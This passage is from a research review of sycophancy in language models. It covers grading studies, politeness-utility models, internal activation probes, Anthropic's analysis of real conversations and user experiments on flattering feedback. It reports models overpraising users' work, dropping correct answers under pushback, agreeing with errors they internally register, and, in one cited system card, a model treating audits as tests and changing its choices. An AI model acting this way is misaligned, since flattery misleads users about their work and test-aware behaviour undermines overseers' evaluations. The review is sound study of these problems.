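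Ordinary correlations were misleading because an overall score can rank writers well on a dimension that the model has not assessed separately. GPT-4.1's single overall score had a rank correlation of 0.927 with the true scores for complexity, while its specific complexity scores reached only 0.848. For the writer's apparent willingness to communicate, the overall score reached 0.910 and the specific scores reached 0.340.

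The new method compares a writer's dimensions with one another. For each dimension d,

z(d) = (score on d − average score on d) / standard deviation of scores on d

gap(d) = average of the writer's z-values − z(d).

A gap of one standard deviation or more above zero counts as a relative weakness, and a gap of one or more below zero counts as a relative strength. Standardising the scores removes the general level and the typical profile, and subtracting each score from the writer's average removes overall merit. The remainder is close to Cronbach's interaction, the part of a profile that differential accuracy measures. A strong writer can therefore have a relative weakness in logic even if their logic is better than most people's.

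Bannò and colleagues scored raters from 0 to 100 on how well they identified these strengths and weaknesses, penalising false alarms more heavily than omissions. A rater that flagged everything would get about 12.

| Rater | Relative weaknesses | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One trained person | 31.4 | 34.6 |

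The paper concludes that models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages only partly support this, since only one model beat the person on weaknesses and another beat the person on strengths. The comparison also slightly favours people, because each person's scores contributed to the true scores. A safer conclusion is that the models were about as good as one trained rater, and all were worse than two raters together.

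GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated at 0.936 with the true scores, far above the 0.775 of a single human rater. Its lead mostly disappeared when the task was to identify what was unusual about an essay, and neither people nor models did well on that task in absolute terms. The true scores may be part of the difficulty. Raters gave each essay an overall score before scoring its dimensions, so their overall impression may have influenced the dimension scores (a halo effect) and blurred the profiles that the models had to match.

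Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found that people and language models agreed more about overall quality than about individual dimensions. They fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small open language models gave 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of estimates of overall quality correlated at only 0.37, but the rank correlation between the three expert raters and the seven largest language models was 0.69. The researchers then measured how far each summary's ratings on each dimension fell from the Rasch predictions. The rank correlation between the experts' deviations and those of the larger language models was only 0.09.

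These figures show the size of the deviations but not their direction, so they don't measure differential accuracy itself. They do suggest that people and models find different judgments hard. The models' ratings were especially erratic on whether a summary matched the facts in the article, and the human ratings on coherence. Because the two Rasch models had separate zero points, the study can't show which group was more lenient.

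### Grades without a user

The prompts in the essay audits don't present the user as the author, so the audits can measure leniency and sensitivity to quality but not the authorship effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the 12 models on the ENEM essays, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues found that it often praised users' moral reasoning too much. The tasks were too different to prove that the model favours users, but the results show that a model can grade essays strictly and still overpraise users on another task.

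A second difference is that users mostly read a model's comments, which may be kinder than its scores. Zhao and colleagues compared the two in the Spanish data, where each model had produced scores and a short comment together. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded about half a point lower than the teachers on a ten-point scale, but 83.5% of its comments contained praise, compared with 63.7% of the teachers' comments. The gap was wider for answers that the teachers gave 0 to 2 points. On these, between 47% and 57% of the models' comments contained praise, compared with 22.6% of the teachers'. The models pointed out a misconception in 5% to 7% of cases, and the teachers in 31.5%.

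Zhao and colleagues' evidence suggests that the models' comments became less positive for bad work but stayed much more positive than the teachers'. Praise was less common for the worst answers than overall, and an automatic measure of tone was lower for them too. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they describe the models' tone as uniformly positive. They also detected praise by searching for phrases such as "you cover" and "correctly", so they counted a plain statement that one part was right as praise.

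That fits the finding of Mathew and colleagues that models' comments generally agree with their own scores. Essays that a model scored higher also got more praise and less criticism from it, particularly for content and organisation. A model's comments can match its scores and still be warmer than a teacher's at every score level. In both studies, the models gave the score and the comment together, which may have made the two more consistent than they would be in a chat where the user only asks for an opinion.

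The Rasch model could measure the authorship effect if the experiment included it. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for the group that a comment targeted, and found that the models' severity often depended on it. For example, all nine models were quicker to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. A study of feedback could use the same kind of term for the author:

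log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − severity − difficulty − step(k) + bonus × own,

where *own* is 1 for the user's own essay and 0 for a stranger's, as in the truth and bias model. Each model would have its own bonus, and a positive value would mean that it is more lenient toward users than toward strangers.

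## Inferring whether a model is being kind or is mistaken

Suppose an essay deserves a 3 out of 10 and a model tells its author that it is worth a 7. The model may have noticed the contradiction in the fourth paragraph and played it down, or it may have missed it. If we knew the model's own assessment of the essay, we could split the error in two:

feedback − true score = (feedback − own assessment) + (own assessment − true score).

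If a model gives an essay a 7 when it deserves a 3, the four-point error can include both softening and misperception. Softening is the difference between the rating the model gives and its own assessment, and misperception is the difference between its own assessment and the deserved score. If the model's own assessment is a 4, three of the four points are softening. If it is a 7, the whole error is misperception. "Own assessment" here means the estimate a researcher could get from the model when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to be polite. It doesn't require the model to have opinions in the way people do.

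We can't tell from ratings alone whether a model is being kind or is mistaken. The asker test helps, but a model that softens its verdict for everyone will pass it, and a model that fails it may actually judge the essay differently when told who wrote it.

The answer affects the remedy. Asking for blunt criticism can remove softening, but it can't make a model notice a contradiction that it missed.

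### A speaker who knows the cake is bad

Researchers can specify what a speaker thinks instead of having to infer it. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) gave 202 people short stories, such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each story stated how many hearts, from zero to three, Ann thought the poem deserved. Participants then chose her reply from eight phrases combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same stories, but with a scale of one to five stars.

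Both teams explained the choices with a model of a speaker who weighs three goals. If s is the number of stars that the speaker thinks the work deserves, the utility of a phrase u is

utility = w₁·log P(s given u) + w₂·(expected stars given u) + w₃·log P(φ given u).

The first term is informational, and it is high when a listener who hears the phrase would guess the speaker's true opinion. The second is social, and it is high when the phrase makes the listener believe that the work is good, whether or not it is. The third is presentational, and it is high when the phrase leads the listener to infer the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The number φ represents this mix, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The speaker chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to exp(α·utility), so a higher α makes the speaker more likely to choose the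 phrase with the highest utility. Yoon and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty for longer phrases, which Murthy and colleagues left out because their models only had to pick a letter.

The invented numbers below show how this works for a one-star cake. The speaker wants to seem both honest and kind.

| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the listener guesses one star | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
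| Stars that the listener expects | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Chance that the speaker seems honest and kind | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Utility with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (mostly informing) | **−0.29** | −0.93 | −2.18 |
| Utility with weights 0.36, 0.11, 0.54 (balanced) | −1.19 | **−0.60** | −1.53 |
| Utility with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 (mostly pleasing) | 0.71 | 1.79 | **2.58** |

"Good" would please the baker more than "not amazing", by 1.3 expected stars, but it would almost hide the speaker's true opinion and make the speaker seem merely nice. Yoon and colleagues estimated the balanced weights for people trying to be both informative and kind. With those weights and an α of 4, the speaker is about 41 times as likely to say "not amazing" as "good". The three speakers choose different phrases even though they have the same opinion of the cake.

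A speaker who mostly wants to inform, but mistakenly thinks the cake deserves four stars, would also say "good". Someone who heard only that reply couldn't tell this mistake from the third speaker's kindness. In the experiments, the story specifies the speaker's opinion of the cake. When a speaker who thinks it deserves one star says "good", the researchers can therefore attribute the reply to the speaker's goals.

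Murthy and colleagues give the example "not amazing", but in the original data, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about the worst work preferred "not terrible" and "not bad", which are hardly true of a poem that deserves no hearts. Ordinary politeness therefore already includes some mild untruth.

### What people and models gave weight to

Researchers can estimate the equation's weights by finding the values that best explain the phrases people chose. Yoon and colleagues did this separately for people told that the speaker wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both.

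| Speaker's goal | Informational weight | Social weight | Presentational weight | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

It is safer to compare weights down a column than across a row, because the terms are in different units. When the goal was kindness, the social weight rose from almost nothing to 0.31, while the informational weight fell only from 0.36 to 0.25. Even people told only to make the listener feel good conveyed some of the truth.

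The presentational term seems to be necessary. A model without the social term explained 96% of the variation in people's choices and the full model explained 97%, but a comparison that penalises extra flexibility favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full model predicted the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad".

Murthy and colleagues fitted the same equation to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They first asked each model whether each phrase was true of work with a given number of stars, to learn how that model used the phrase. This addresses a version of Cronbach's worry that raters use a scale's words differently, since a model that applies "good" to two-star cakes isn't flattering the baker when it calls one good.

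With no stated goal, models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, meaning they chose phrases that made the speaker seem more concerned with honesty. Murthy and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, but they compared different models. For Anthropic, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, and for OpenAI, GPT-4o without reasoning to o4-mini with reasoning. Within the same model, low and medium reasoning effort gave nearly the same φ. The difference may therefore come from newer training instead of reasoning.

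Stating a goal moved the models in the expected directions. Prompts to be informative raised the informational weight and φ, while prompts to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the presentational weight. These shifts were larger than those in people, but the models' instructions were also stronger. People were told that the speaker wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback", whereas the models were told, in both the system prompt and the question, to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback".

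The paper bases its link to sycophancy on this last condition. Murthy and colleagues hypothesised that a sycophantic speaker would have a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. Such a speaker cares more about seeming kind than about making the listener feel good. All three model families showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good.

That is weak evidence about sycophancy, because the models were following an instruction to put feelings before information. The researchers suggest testing models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, but had not done so. The pattern is also hard to interpret because, according to Yoon and colleagues, speakers who want to seem kind and speakers who want to please both prefer very positive phrases. When φ is low, the social and presentational terms therefore favour similar replies, and the data may not show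 clearly which term should get the weight. On held-out data, the average squared error was 0.03 for the fitted weights and 0.06 for randomly chosen ones, which is only moderately reassuring.

The training experiments are more informative about where softening comes from. Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, on two preference datasets using two training methods. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data produced a higher social weight than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. Since the stories fixed the speaker's opinion, this difference can't come from worse judgment of cakes or poems. The starting model mattered more than the dataset, though, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

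### What a fixed opinion leaves out

Stating the true opinion in the prompt rules out the possibility that a model missed the flaw. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) did this in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, using the same stories, and found that models sometimes kept to softened phrases about poor work even when the speaker's goal was purely to inform. People with that goal often chose "bad".

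However, the experiment contains no essay to misjudge and no user to please. In the original wording, the model predicts what Ann would say to Bob, and a model that predicts a white lie may only be describing people accurately. Murthy and colleagues also used the wordings "What should I say?" and "What would you say?", but the listener is still a character in a story. A model could behave very differently with real users. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, GPT-4o's choices without a stated goal correlated at 0.99 with its choices when the goal was to inform. Yet OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users, although that may not have been the version tested.

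Eight phrases also leave out most of the ways to soften a verdict. Zhao and Hawkins had people and three models write their own replies to the same stories. Of 1,248 replies, 527 judged the work with an adjective, and only 35 of those used a negation such as "wasn't bad". For poor work, the models often paired a compliment with a suggestion. How much a student could learn from such a reply depends on how specific the suggestion is, and the equation cannot represent that.

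In the free replies, people hedged less as the work got better, but the models kept hedging even when the work was good. Zhao and Hawkins warn that readers may take hedged praise to mean that the work is worse than the speaker thinks. Feedback can therefore come across as less favorable than the model's assessment, which looks like the opposite of flattery.

All the commercial models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The method applies unchanged to newer models, but the estimated weights may not be accurate for them.

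### Agreement and praise inside a model

Another approach is to look for signs of softening in the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* uses these numbers to compare three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement means repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise means adding an exaggerated compliment. If a user proposes that 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

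For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the numbers over replies that showed it and over replies that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the further a new reply lies along it, the more strongly that reply shows the behaviour. The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

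In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly unrelated to both in every layer, with a similarity below 0.2. Four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B, had a similar structure.

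The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity while it answered, to see whether this changed one behaviour without the others. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the targeted behaviour, with the largest change in either of the other two in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
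| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Even when two replies both endorse the user's answer, the model's internal activity differs depending on whether it would have given that answer itself. This difference comes close to showing whether the model is agreeing out of kindness or by mistake.

The researchers couldn't make the same distinction for praise. Whether 18 − 12 is 5 can be checked, but they write that praise has no objective ground truth because whether a compliment is genuine depends on context, appropriateness and intent. They therefore made all the praise deliberately excessive. They added the compliments to the replies and introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling a subtraction "brilliant" would be unwarranted. As a result, the praise direction might respond the same way to a deserved compliment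 on an excellent proof.

The test of steering was narrow too. The model had to complete the words "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering. This tested praise of a person, but most of the excess praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues later measured with SyPr was for the user's answer or idea. The researchers also point out that no realistic benchmark for praise existed to check their result against.

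Kindness is easier to distinguish from error when the work has a checkable answer. If a model reliably solves a problem but calls a user's wrong solution "correct and elegant", the praise contradicts the model's own answer. But models mostly overpraise work that has no checkable answer, so this comparison is usually impossible.

### Looking for a private estimate

The simplest way to get a model's own assessment is to ask for it in a separate conversation, as Li and colleagues did when they compared verdicts on a narrator with replies to the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) applies the same idea to factual errors in several languages. Models objected to a false statement more often when asked to verify it than when it came up in an ordinary request for information, and this gap was smallest for the Qwen 3.5 models. When models did correct users, they mixed the correction with affirmation.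 A gap between the two conditions shows that a model was able to detect the error, but not that it did so while answering the ordinary request, because asking a model to check a statement can make it examine the statement more closely.

Some researchers try to tell whether a model is being kind or is mistaken by examining its internals as it replies. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models and found that largely the same components respond to a false statement whether it appears on its own or as a user's belief. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The same components were also active when the user offered an opinion with no correct answer, but their signal pointed in an unrelated direction. Judging an essay is closer to giving an opinion than to stating a fact, so the conclusion may not extend to praise.

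Even on factual questions, a model that registers an error and agrees anyway may not be doing so out of kindness. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that it may be giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence. The same could happen with feedback. If a user says "I think this is my best essay", the remark might raise the model's own assessment of the essay. A researcher who measured that assessment only after the remark would then find no softening, so it has to be measured both before and after.

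In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to reading a model's private estimate. They asked models whether an answer was correct, then reworded the question in ways such as "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity under the original question had an AUROC of 0.815, which dropped to 0.650 under the negated one. They identified how the activity typically changes when only the instructions change, and removed that part from the classifier. Its AUROC under the negated question recovered to 0.802. When a model's answers to the two questions contradicted each other, the corrected classifier's reading still matched the model's answer to the original question, with an AUROC of 0.953.

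These models had no user to please, yet their replies did not express a judgment that could be read from their internal states. A mismatch between a model's internal estimate and its feedback may therefore come from trouble with the form of the reply rather than from flattery.

Jang and colleagues studied yes-or-no judgments of correctness, logical entailment and safety in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Extending their method to praise would require more than adapting it to longer answers, because it assumes that different instructions change how a model expresses its judgment but not the judgment itself. If a researcher treated "I wrote this" as another instruction and removed its effect, they would also remove any real change in the model's assessment, which is part of what they want to measure.

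No published study seems to have compared a model's internal estimate of the quality of a user's essay, code or plan with the feedback the model gave. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) suggests that such a study could easily go wrong. The paper's classifiers were trained to tell true from false statements using a model's internal activity. They worked well across facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but their AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on cases where the model had abandoned its own answer to match a user's belief. A classifier trained on all the kinds of case together did well on those cases too. An estimate of essay quality calibrated on neutral requests might likewise fail when the author is the one asking, so the training examples should include requests from authors.

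The other difficulty is that a classifier may be detecting something other than the model's assessment. In one test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's internal activity predicted whether its written conclusions were correct with an AUROC of 0.818. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted it with an AUROC of 0.947. Longer and tidier essays also tend to get higher marks, so an internal signal that tracks expert scores might reflect only length and tidiness. To count as the model's own assessment, the signal would have to predict expert scores better than such features do. Ideally, it would also change when someone adds a contradiction to the essay and changes nothing else.

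## Praise in real use and how users judge it

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that researchers wrote. Records of ordinary conversations can show how models treat people who bring their own questions, but nobody knows how good those people's ideas and plans were. Users' ratings of the replies are easy to collect, but they partly measure how pleasant the reply was, so they don't reliably show whether the praise was deserved.

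### Real conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis of a million conversations from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, researchers used a classifier to find about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each one for sycophancy, considering whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

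This check flagged 9% of the conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those giving relationship advice. Relationship advice made up 12% of the sample, so it accounted for about a third of the flagged conversations.

A conversation could count toward the 9% if Claude gave up a sound position without paying a compliment, so the figure isn't a rate of overpraise. Most requests for feedback on essays or code would also fall outside the sample. But in one of Anthropic's examples, a user wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied with excessive flattery, while the newer Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge.

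Anthropic links the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice to pushback, but its figures explain very little of the difference. Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra six points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, while the rate for relationships was about 18 points above the average for the other domains. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else may matter more, such as Claude getting only one person's account of a quarrel.

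The quality of users' ideas could also differ between domains. A model that overpraises 30% of bad ideas, whatever the subject, would overpraise in 9% of conversations in a domain where 30% of ideas are bad, and in 24% in a domain where 80% are bad. Without true scores, a researcher can't tell a more sycophantic model from one that receives more bad ideas.

The classifier also has to rate merit, and it may overrate ideas in the same way as the models it checks. If it rates an ordinary idea as insightful, it will rate praise for that idea as proportionate. Its errors could make the measured rate of 9% quite different from the true rate. If it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rate is about 5%. If it catches only half of them and wrongly flags none of the others, the true rate is 18%. Anthropic's researchers checked a small subset of the classifier's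 decisions by hand.

Users who want praise may also differ from other users in what they submit and how they ask about it. Someone who writes "be honest, is this any good?" and someone who writes "isn't this great?" may get different replies because of the question, the work or both. Anthropic avoided part of this problem when comparing models by having newer models continue the same real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. A change in users can't explain that difference, but the conversations came from people who had clicked a feedback button, who may not be typical. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations, but it can't say how much this contributed because much else had changed between versions.

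### What a model knows about the user

Most tests start with an empty conversation, but a regular user's chatbot may have weeks of messages to draw on. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They based all ten on Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

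A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers compared replies written with no conversation history, with a student's full history, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
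| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

With a memory profile, Gemini went from blaming the user in most cases to clearing the user in about three-quarters of them. The scenarios stayed the same, so differences in the users' conduct can't explain the change. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile.

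The researchers also tried histories made of conversations that had nothing to do with the student. These raised Gemini's rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15. Much of the effect of a real history on these two models may therefore have come from its length. The result for Llama is less certain because many of the histories made its replies nonsensical, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

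OpenAI wrote that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The statement comes from its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Failing to blame someone for a quarrel is different from overpraising their essay, but the same design would work for essays if researchers submitted one fixed essay with many users' histories. Comparing a history full of praise for the user's earlier work with an equally long one full of criticism would be especially informative.

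### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports measurements of both sycophancy and "wet blanket" responses, which it defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing in tone. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave wet blanket responses slightly more often.

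Reporting both measures makes it harder for a developer to present a colder model as a more honest one. But like the coldness score in FIGS, the second measure doesn't show whether a model withholds deserved praise.

A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use if it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The card gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test of flattery could praise less than it does with users, which is a good reason to study real conversations despite their gaps.

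### How flattery looks to an onlooker

The Social Sycophancy Scale, by Rehani and colleagues, measures how sycophantic a chatbot appears to people who read its conversations. The researchers began with 30 statements covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy, such as deference and excessive agreement. After two rounds of ratings by 291 people each, they kept the eight statements that worked best. Ratings from a third sample of 295 people fit a three-factor structure reasonably well.

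In the second and third studies, some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. On the scale from 1 to 5, the flattering chatbots scored 4.09 and 3.94 in the two studies, and the challenging ones scored 2.70 and 2.92. The scale can therefore distinguish chatbots that behave very differently, though this is an easy test. Readers also rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how good its information was and whether they would use it. The table gives the correlations in the two studies.

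| Factor | What the chatbot did | Trust | Information quality | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and sought the user's favour | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | Seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and the user | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |

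Readers liked enthusiasm and disliked flattery, so a single sycophancy score hides two opposite relationships. The total score was almost unrelated to trust (−0.08 and −0.11).

By design, the scale doesn't use true scores, so researchers can use it for topics without a right answer. As a result, it can't separate deserved from undeserved support. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right gets a high score for uncritical agreement, just like one that agrees with a user who is wrong. The item on flattery includes the word "excessive", but readers have to decide what counts as excessive.

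The readers were also judging compliments given to someone else, and a person may easily spot flattery in a stranger's conversation but miss it in their own.

### Users prefer replies that take their side

People react differently when the reply is about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the endorsing replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

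| Rating | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. They often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking users whether feedback was honest is a weak test of its honesty.

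In the first study, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The difference in tone had no detectable effect on how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Taking the participant's side seems to have mattered more than friendly wording.

These results conflict with the onlookers' ratings less than they appear to. Endorsing someone's conduct is close to uncritical agreement, which neither raised nor lowered the onlookers' ratings, and it need not involve lavish compliments. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. None of these studies asked people to rate undeserved praise of their own work.

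### Four styles of feedback on writing

In November 2026, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* addressed that question more directly. They gave GPT-5.4 mini four styles. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy first, point out flaws and skip unnecessary praise, the soft sycophantic version to lead with affirmation and raise concerns gently, and the hard sycophantic version never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline had no added style instructions.

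When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to factual questions, final accuracy differed widely among the four styles. It was 81.9% for the objective style, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft style and 8.7% for the hard style. On ordinary questions without such pressure, accuracy was between 53% and 55% for all four, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable.

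The researchers also measured feedback positivity with Sharma and colleagues' test. They excluded ties, so a score of 50% would mean that the user's statement had no effect.

| Statement added | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I wrote" the text | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" the text | 48.0% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| "I really like" the text | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

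When the user claimed authorship, the ordinary model's comments became more positive in about four out of five cases. Instructions to please the user barely increased this share, and instructions to be objective reduced the effect without removing it.

In the writing experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback in one of the four styles, and made all the revisions themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, using the rubric of the TOEFL English test. It was not told which feedback style a writer had received or whether a draft was the first or the final one.

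| Style | Average gain | Final score relative to baseline, adjusted for the first draft (95% interval) | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | +0.027 (−0.126 to 0.179) | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 0.285 | – | 8.9 |
| Soft sycophantic | 0.316 | +0.042 (−0.120 to 0.203) | 6.7 |
| Hard sycophantic | 0.239 | +0.036 (−0.114 to 0.186) | 8.8 |

The raw gains seem about a tenth of a point larger for objective feedback than for hard sycophantic feedback. The difference disappears when the researchers adjust for first-draft quality, which suggests that the objective group started with weaker emails and had more room to improve. The adjusted final scores showed no detectable difference between the four styles (p = 0.959).

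People who received objective feedback added the most text, but only the difference from the soft style, about eight words, was statistically clear. The extra words did not detectably raise the grade. The grader had instructions not to reward length alone, and adding a sentence to a complaint about headphones doesn't necessarily improve it.

### What the null result leaves open

The intervals are more informative than the p-value of 0.959, which doesn't mean a 96% chance that the styles were equally good. They make it unlikely that any style differed from the baseline by much more than 0.2 points on the five-point scale, which is small compared with the whole scale but large compared with the average gain of 0.296. The result is consistent with hard sycophantic feedback reducing the final score by 0.11 points relative to the baseline, about 40% of the baseline group's gain.

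The study may also have made sycophantic feedback more useful than it would be elsewhere. All four styles also came with the same instructions to help participants improve their drafts, for example by identifying grammar problems and checking whether the email covered every required point, so even the hard sycophantic feedback might mention a missing detail. The emails were short, and 64% of the participants described their English as advanced. Flattery could do more damage when a writer depends on someone else to notice a hidden contradiction in a long argument.

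Everyone received feedback from a model, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from rereading the draft. The grader was another OpenAI model and may have shared some of the feedback model's preferences.

The most serious harm from false praise might be to writers' beliefs about their work, which wouldn't appear in the revised text. A student could fix every comma, get the same grade as everyone else and still wrongly believe that the essay is ready for publication. Naveed and Fain did not ask the writers how good they thought their emails were, so the null result can't show whether sycophantic feedback made them overconfident. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the largest effects were on people's beliefs about themselves.

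### Why approval can't be the true score

The writing study also didn't ask participants to rate the feedback. The ratings of the four styles come from a separate experiment in which 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the objective style lower than the others. The table gives the size of the difference after adjusting for the topic and each participant's initial views.

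| Rating | Baseline above objective | Soft above objective | Hard above objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated my viewpoint respectfully | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Satisfied with the conversation | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective style 0.52 points less than the baseline. The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic style on any of the three ratings, so making an already agreeable model more agreeable did not detectably improve how users rated it.

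The researchers call this an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions for the objective style also called for brevity and little praise, and people may have disliked those traits more than the disagreement.

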